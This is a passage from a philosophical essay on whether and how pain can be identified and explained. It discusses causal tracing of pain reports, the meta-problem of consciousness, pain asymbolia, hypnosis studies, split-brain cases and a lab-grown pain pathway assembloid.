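His test is to trace a report of pain back through its causes. If the causes end in a rule that produces the words whether or not anything felt pain, the report is mere assertion. If they lead to a feeling that helps produce the words, the report is true, and the investigator has identified what is suffering.

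Cooper was certain that any conventional computer's reports would be mere assertion. He argued that a person could carry out any program by hand without any feeling influencing the steps, like the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. When someone asked how he knew the room wasn't conscious, Cooper said it might be, but its feelings would have no effect on the program.

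Cooper is right about the machine with the label, because its words would be the same whatever it felt, if anything. But his argument about all programs would also apply to people. Each step in a nerve cell is an ordinary chemical or electrical event, and if that is enough to make a report mere assertion, human reports of pain are mere assertion too. Cooper partly accepted this. He allowed that feelings might turn out to be a fiction, but he hoped investigators would find the missing mechanism in the brain, perhaps in some quantum process.

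His test also assumes that the feeling would be at some particular point on the trail. If pain is a compound property, an investigator who checks each point separately could miss it. They would have to examine the whole process, including whether it captures the machine's attention, changes its goals and trains it to avoid damage. None of this happens in the machine with the label, but it might in a more complex program.

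Cooper imagined a programmer writing the label, but nobody writes one for a language model. The model learns to talk about pain from text that people have written, so the causes of its pain reports would largely trace back to people's reports of their own pain. That is a good reason to give its words little weight as evidence of pain, though it doesn't show that the model feels nothing.

One participant in the discussion said that people had already tried tracing reports of feelings to their causes, and had found an explanation that involved nerve cells firing but not feelings. Cooper replied that they hadn't traced the reports far enough. He said a real feeling would have to affect the brain physically, and that we might be mistaking its effects for random noise. A critic objected that thinking must withstand noise at that level, or the random motion of heat would overwhelm it.

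The critic makes a good point about isolated random disturbances. Many tiny pushes in the same direction could still produce a spoken word. But they would also change how often neurons fired, so Cooper would need the kind of new law that Carroll considers unlikely.

### What a complete explanation would leave open

Suppose that neuroscientists eventually trace the words "my tooth hurts" all the way from an inflamed tooth, through the nerves and brain, to the muscles of the mouth, without finding any gap or unexplained push. This would be strong evidence against feelings with their own physical powers. Supporters of the other four views could all accept the explanation:

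- If feeling is a compound property, some of the activity along the way makes up the pain.
- If feeling is strongly emergent but powerless, some of the activity produces the pain as well as the words.
- If the parts feel, the neuroscientists have described from outside something that consists of feeling.
- If illusionism is true, some of the activity makes the speaker believe in a feeling that doesn't exist.

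We can't check a report of pain the way we check a car's fuel gauge, by tracing its wires to the tank. We know what an empty tank is and can look inside, but people disagree about what would count as finding the pain. As another participant told Cooper, feelings might be identical to something already in the explanation of the report. A complete trace of the report's causes wouldn't show whether they are.

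In 2018 David Chalmers named a related task the meta-problem of consciousness. The task is to explain why people believe and say that consciousness is so hard to explain. They say, for instance, that pain can't just be brain activity, or that they can imagine a zombie. Saying such things is behaviour, so Chalmers thinks science can in principle explain it in the usual way. Cooper wanted to find out whether reports of feeling are true, but researchers can work on the meta-problem without deciding that first.

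A solution could still make some views more plausible than others. Suppose people think pain is more than brain activity because the brain represents its own states without representing the nerve cells involved. Illusionists would welcome this, since they already think such beliefs come from how the brain represents itself. Anyone who thinks pain really is something more would have to explain why people are right about it, when the same cause would have produced their belief even if pain were only brain activity.

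This is hardest for people who believe that feelings have no effects. Carroll points out that in a zombie world, a zombie version of him would write the same article about consciousness, and a zombie Philip Goff would write the same book. The zombies would introspect and report that their experiences were real. Carroll concludes that the zombie argument undermines itself, because it gives us a reason to distrust introspection, and introspection was why people looked beyond physics.

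Someone who believes that feelings have no effects can answer that a law of nature connects each pain with the brain activity that causes a report of pain, so our reports are reliably true. But if pains do nothing, the law could have connected that activity with pleasure, and people would still have groaned, held their jaws and said that it hurt. Cooper described the same mismatch when he imagined connecting the magic box the wrong way round. If feelings have no effects, it would be remarkable luck that ours match what we say about them.

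Panpsychists have less trouble, because they think feeling makes matter behave as it does. But they also say that physics describes only what matter does, so some other inner nature might have had the same effects, and people would have made the same reports. If pain is a compound property or a brain state, this can't happen, because the pain is part of the activity that produces the reports.

The same point limits what illusionists can conclude from a solution to the meta-problem. A neuroscientist can explain why someone believes there is a chair in the room by describing wood, light and nerve cells, without using the word "chair". The belief is still true, because the wood she described is a chair. Likewise, an explanation of why people believe they are in pain might describe only nerve cells, and some of the activity it describes might still be pain.

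## Evidence from brains divided, altered and assembled

Doctors and experimenters know a good deal about what happens to pain when a stroke damages part of the brain, when hypnosis changes how someone experiences a burn, and when a surgeon cuts the main connection between the brain's two halves. No neuroscientist has yet traced a complaint of toothache through every cell that helps to cause it. In 2025 a group at Stanford assembled a human pain pathway from separately grown pieces.

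### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

Someone with a burnt hand can say how strong the pain is and how much it bothers her. Pain researchers call the first its intensity, which belongs to the sensory side of pain, and the second its unpleasantness. The two usually rise and fall together, but in pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows brain damage, they seem not to.

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who hardly reacted when pricked, pinched or struck with a hard object, and who never tried to avoid the investigator. Schilder had recorded eleven such cases by 1930, according to the German article *Pain asymbolia*. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total to date at about thirty.

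Six of these patients come from a 1988 study by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues. All six recognised pain, but none reported any unpleasant feeling. Fink (2011), in *Independence and Connections of Pain and Suffering*, describes one patient who let the doctors prick and pinch all four limbs for a long time, and who sometimes held out his hands for more and laughed. Such patients can tell a prick from heat and rate how strong it is, which a person who felt no pain couldn't do.

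However, they may have lost more than the unpleasantness of pain. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* notes that none of the six patients reacted to threatening gestures and that five ignored verbal threats. Perhaps they had stopped caring what happened to their bodies. This would fit Metzinger's view that suffering requires a creature to identify with the bad state, and would make asymbolia weaker evidence that pain itself has a removable part.

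It is also unclear which damage causes the condition. The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that injury to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, breaks the connection between an area that registers sensations and the areas involved in emotion. Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, but it often extended into neighbouring regions. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that no later study had reproduced the finding of asymbolia after insula damage, and that some patients with such damage become more sensitive to pain. The patient it describes had lost much of the insula on both sides, and much of two other regions that researchers associate with emotion, but was still emotionally aware of pain.

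### Hypnosis and hot water

Strokes rarely damage only the area a researcher is interested in. Pierre Rainville and colleagues instead tried to separate the two sides of pain in healthy people, in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997). They chose eight people who respond strongly to hypnosis (Miltner, Franz and Naumann, *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*, 2024). Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Hypnosis and pain research (hypnotic analgesia research)* reports that the participants held a hand in water at either a neutral 35°C or a painful 47°C while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains.

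They did this while fully alert, then under hypnosis with no suggestion about pain, and then under hypnosis with suggestions that the pain would be more unpleasant or less. After each scan they rated the pain's intensity and unpleasantness. The suggestions changed the ratings of unpleasantness but not of intensity.

In the scans, the painful water increased blood flow in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the increase was larger when participants found the pain more unpleasant. The primary somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and other sensations from the body, responded about equally whether they found the pain more or less unpleasant.

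The same group then reversed the experiment with ten volunteers in *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain* (2001). This time the suggestions were about intensity, and the clearest change was in the somatosensory cortex. But Rainville (1998), in *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation*, reports that when suggestions made a pain feel stronger or weaker, its unpleasantness changed too. So people can mind a pain less without feeling it less, but when they feel it less, they usually mind it less too. We would expect this if unpleasantness is largely a response to the sensation.

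The scans are some evidence that the participants weren't only telling the hypnotist what he wanted to hear, because it is hard to change blood flow in one brain region deliberately. But the scans alone couldn't have shown that the change concerned unpleasantness, so the experimenters also had to ask the participants what they felt. Price and Aydede (2006), in *The Experimental Use of Introspection in the Scientific Study of Pain*, argue that the whole field depends on such reports, since nobody can find out which brain activity goes with which experience without knowing when the experience occurs and what it is like.

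Reports can also fail for reasons other than suggestion. *Pain in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a review from May 2026, found that patients with the disease report less intense pain than healthy older people in comparable conditions, but still show pain in other ways. They may still feel the pain but have lost some of their ability to describe it.

Recent work has mostly confirmed that hypnosis can change one side of pain more than the other. *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia* (2026) still relies on Rainville's result, and concludes that the effect depends on what the hypnotist suggests, not on hypnosis alone. The review also finds that suggestions mainly alter the brain's later, evaluative responses to a painful stimulus and have less effect on the earliest sensory ones. It describes some of the evidence as mixed, and the effects vary from person to person. In the experiment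 reported in *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation*, participants rated the intensity of electric shocks at an average of 40 after suggestions of less pain, 46 after neutral ones and 56 after suggestions of more pain. The changes were larger in people who were more open to suggestion, and Rainville had selected only such people.

Researchers have revised the idea that the sensation of pain and the distress it causes each have their own place in the brain. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a review from October 2025, still says that damage to the anterior cingulate cortex makes pain less distressing while leaving the sensation intact. But it adds that, in newer studies, the injuries behind different pain disorders affect shared networks rather than isolated sites. The patient who had lost much of the cingulate cortex but could still find pain distressing also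 shows that activity there can correlate with unpleasantness in most people without being necessary for it.

### Is an ordinary pain one feeling or two?

The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience, and kept the word "unpleasant" when it revised the definition in 2020. Fink thinks this is a mistake. He asks whether a pain is primitive or composed of simpler experiences. He doesn't trust introspection to decide, because an experience can feel seamless and still have separable aspects. For instance, most of us see movement as a smooth flow, but people with motion blindness see only a series of snapshots.

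He therefore looks for people who have one aspect without the other. Before he tried chocolate that was 99 per cent cocoa, he had only tasted sweet chocolate, and he could easily have concluded that sweetness was essential to the taste. He argues that asymbolia shows that pain need not be unpleasant, and that itching shows that unpleasantness need not involve pain. The burning of chilli feels much the same on the tongue as in the eye, where we certainly call it pain, so people who enjoy spicy food are enjoying a mild pain. He also retells a surgeon's story about a woman in India who had a lobotomy because of severe cramps. Years later she told the surgeon that the pain was still agonising but that she didn't mind it.

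Fink concludes that pain is a perception, that unpleasantness is an emotion, and that an ordinary toothache combines the two so tightly that they feel like one thing. *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative* (December 2025) agrees that pain can lose its badness, citing advanced meditators and patients who feel detached from themselves.

Fink's examples don't quite show that unpleasantness is a separate part. A trumpet note can have almost no loudness, and things other than trumpets can be loud, but loudness isn't a further sound that accompanies the note. Likewise, the unpleasantness in an itch comes with the itching. To show that unpleasantness is a part in the full sense, Fink would need a case of unpleasantness that wasn't the unpleasantness of anything. He rejects the view that unpleasantness is a dimension of pain, yet he compares the two to the hue and saturation of a colour,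 which are usually thought of as two dimensions of one thing.

Massin, in *Suffering Pains*, separates pain and suffering even further. He uses "suffering" only for the emotional attitude, which is narrower than the word's usual sense in this report. He says a pain has a location and can move, for example from someone's foot up her leg, whereas suffering has no location and is always about something, such as a pain, a loss or an injustice. On his view, suffering is the fitting response to pain, as fear is to danger, and asymbolic patients fail to respond that way.

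Philosophers who deny that pains are literally in the body point out that a person with a sore finger in her mouth doesn't have a pain in her mouth. Massin replies that if the finger had a tumour, she wouldn't have a tumour in her mouth either, yet the tumour is in the finger. This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain the pains people feel in limbs they have lost. Massin says he is only describing how we ordinarily think about and experience pain, and he deliberately leaves out the brain.

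On Massin's account, the foot hurts but the person suffers. So arguing that pain in the foot makes the foot a part that feels doesn't help anyone who wants to reject claim (4).

### Components that are felt and components that aren't

The claim that suffering has felt components, such as a burning sensation and its unpleasantness, is easy to confuse with the claim that suffering is built from unfelt components, such as the movements of charged particles in nerve cells. Only the second claim denies (5), the principle that a whole cannot feel unless some of its smallest parts feel.

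Asymbolia and the hypnosis experiments are evidence for the first claim. When the unpleasantness goes, the person still feels a sensation and can rate it. This tells us that pain can be split into sensation and unpleasantness, but since both are feelings, it doesn't explain how parts that feel nothing could produce either one.

Researchers identify the two sides of pain by asking people to rate them, and people can rate only what they feel, so the method more or less guarantees that both sides are felt. An unfelt component of pain could show up on a brain scan, but calling it a component of the pain rather than a cause of it would require a theory of what pain is.

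Still, the findings bear somewhat on the second claim. Samuel Clarke thought consciousness was so plainly single and undivided that it could belong only to a soul without parts. But if a toothache can feel like one thing while its aspects vary separately, this feeling of unity is poor evidence that the toothache has no parts, and even weaker evidence that the sufferer has none. Someone who thinks feeling has hidden unfeeling parts can at least say that introspection wouldn't have revealed them.

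Asymbolia also gives functionalists some support. In these patients, the awfulness of pain, which functionalist definitions seemed to leave out, disappears along with the flinching, avoidance and worry. That is what we would expect if being awful largely consists in having those effects. But the patients still feel the pricks, and functionalists must explain that sensation as well.

### One subject or two in a divided brain

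The corpus callosum is a band of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing people who had had this operation. When a word appeared briefly on the left of a screen, only the right hemisphere received it, and patients usually said they had seen nothing. Yet their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out the object the word named.

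In a later experiment, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. His right hand chose a picture of a chicken and his left hand chose one of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that controls speech had apparently not seen the snow, so it made up a reason.

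Such results led many people to think that the operation produces two subjects in one head. Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this in 2017. Their two patients could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, in words or with either hand, but couldn't compare two things on opposite sides. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious subject. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz replied that one hemisphere can pass hints to the other through small movements of the eyes or body, and that some pathways below the cortex survive the operation. If so, two subjects could cooperate and appear to be one.

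Neither side can settle this by showing the patients more pictures, because two cooperating subjects may give the same answers as one. How much of the callosum is cut may also matter. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues reported that about a centimetre of spared fibres at the back of the callosum was enough to keep activity in the two hemispheres coordinated.

Philosophers disagree about what split-brain cases show. Tim Bayne has suggested that there is one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres. Elizabeth Schechter thinks there are two subjects, who together are one person. Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that there may be no whole number of minds in a split-brain patient, and that our ordinary idea of a single mind may not fit the facts about brains.

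The question is even harder for pain, because most of the experiments used vision or touch, and pain signals from one hand reach both hemispheres to some extent. If there are two subjects in a patient who burns her left hand, both may suffer. We couldn't dismiss the second pain as we might with two brains that differ by one neuron, because the hemispheres share no cortex.

If surgeons can turn one subject into two by cutting fibres, then the number of sufferers depends on how the parts of a brain are connected, as people who think the sufferer is a composite would expect. This is a problem for Barnett, who concluded from pairs of people that whatever feels must be simple, but it doesn't refute him. A believer in simple souls can say that the operation gives the body a second soul, or that one soul now receives its information through two separate channels. The first reply needs a law linking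 surgery to new souls, and the second makes it strange that the patient can't combine the two sets of information.

Even on the two-subject view, dividing the brain produces two smaller things that feel. So split-brain cases, like asymbolia, don't show whether feeling can come from parts that feel nothing.

### A pain pathway assembled in a dish

Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford started with parts that almost everyone assumes feel nothing. *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain* (Goldman, 2025) describes the experiment, which the group published in *Nature* in April 2025. The researchers turned skin cells from volunteers into stem cells, then used chemical signals to grow four kinds of neural organoid, a small ball of nerve tissue. Each organoid was under 2.5 millimetres across and contained nearly a million cells.

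The four kinds correspond to the four stages through which a pain signal passes on its way from the skin:

- the sensory neurons just outside the spinal cord, whose fibres detect damage;
- the back part of the spinal cord;
- the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain;
- the somatosensory cortex.

The researchers placed the four organoids in a row. After about 100 days, the organoids had fused into a strip roughly a centimetre long, which Pașca calls an assembloid, and neurons in each piece had formed working connections with the next. Waves of activity then began to travel along the strip without any stimulus, from the sensory organoid to the spinal, thalamic and cortical ones in turn. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, set off such waves at once.

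The group also altered Nav1.7, a protein that sensory neurons need to signal pain normally. People with one rare kind of mutation in it are extremely sensitive to pain, and people with another kind feel none. Assembloids whose sensory organoid had the first kind of mutation produced waves more often. When the researchers disabled the protein, they were surprised to find that the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the rest of the strip no longer fired in step with them. The coordinated wave therefore depended on more than whether the sensory neurons fired.

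Pașca said of these waves that "the brain is more than the sum of its parts." Cooper held that nothing is ever more than the sum of its parts, but the two could agree about the assembloid. No single organoid can send a wave through all four stages, and the wave presumably follows from how the cells work and how they connect. That makes it a compound property, like an oscillator's frequency, even though the researchers didn't design the connections and couldn't have calculated the result in advance.

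Pașca says the assembloid doesn't feel pain. It passes signals along but lacks the other brain regions that people need to experience pain as unpleasant. It has about 4 million cells, compared with about 170 billion in an adult brain, and resembles an early stage of fetal development. In The Scientist's *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish*, an outside expert named Bannister agrees that it can't model the experience of pain, but points to a different missing part, the pathway the brain uses to send signals back down to the spinal cord.

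Both are probably right that the strip feels nothing, but no one has measured this, and the strip can't report anything. Pașca's reason also applies more directly to unpleasantness than to sensation. If asymbolic patients feel pricks that don't bother them, the absence of the regions that make pain unpleasant doesn't by itself rule out a bare sensation. The tissue's small size and immaturity are better reasons to doubt that it has even a bare sensation.

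Each of the main views can accept everything the researchers observed:

- Someone who thinks feeling is a compound property will see the waves as a small step in the right direction. Enough further organisation of the right kind would amount to pain, though nobody can yet say what kind that is.
- A strong emergentist will say that the waves follow from ordinary chemistry and that pain wouldn't. Whether the strip feels depends on whether its arrangement is one that the special law covers.
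- A panpsychist believes that the particles in the dish had some form of feeling before Pașca's group joined anything. She has to ask whether the joined cells make up a single subject, and the waves don't tell her.
- A believer in simple sufferers will say that joining tissue can't produce a sufferer, unless a soul or some other simple subject comes to be connected with it.
- An illusionist will ask whether the strip represents itself as being in an awful state. It has no obvious means of doing so.
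- Someone who thinks suffering needs no owner could allow a pain in the dish that belonged to nobody, but would still have to say which activity was the pain.

The strip also shows why nobody should take literally the philosophers' stock example that pain is the firing of C-fibres. If it were, the right sensory neurons firing in a dish would be enough for pain, even without a cortex. Most identity theorists would now identify pain with some activity of a whole brain.

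If a laboratory added the missing regions one at a time, it could watch for activity like that of people who say they are in pain, and a close match would worry most of us. But the tissue might begin to feel gradually, passing through borderline cases, or all at once, or not at all, and the recordings might look the same in each case. Pașca's group is working on a more modest change. It is trying to make the assembloid mature faster so that it more closely resembles the adult pathway. A more mature assembloid would be a better model of how pain signals travel, but it would still lack the regions that, according to Pașca, make pain unpleasant.
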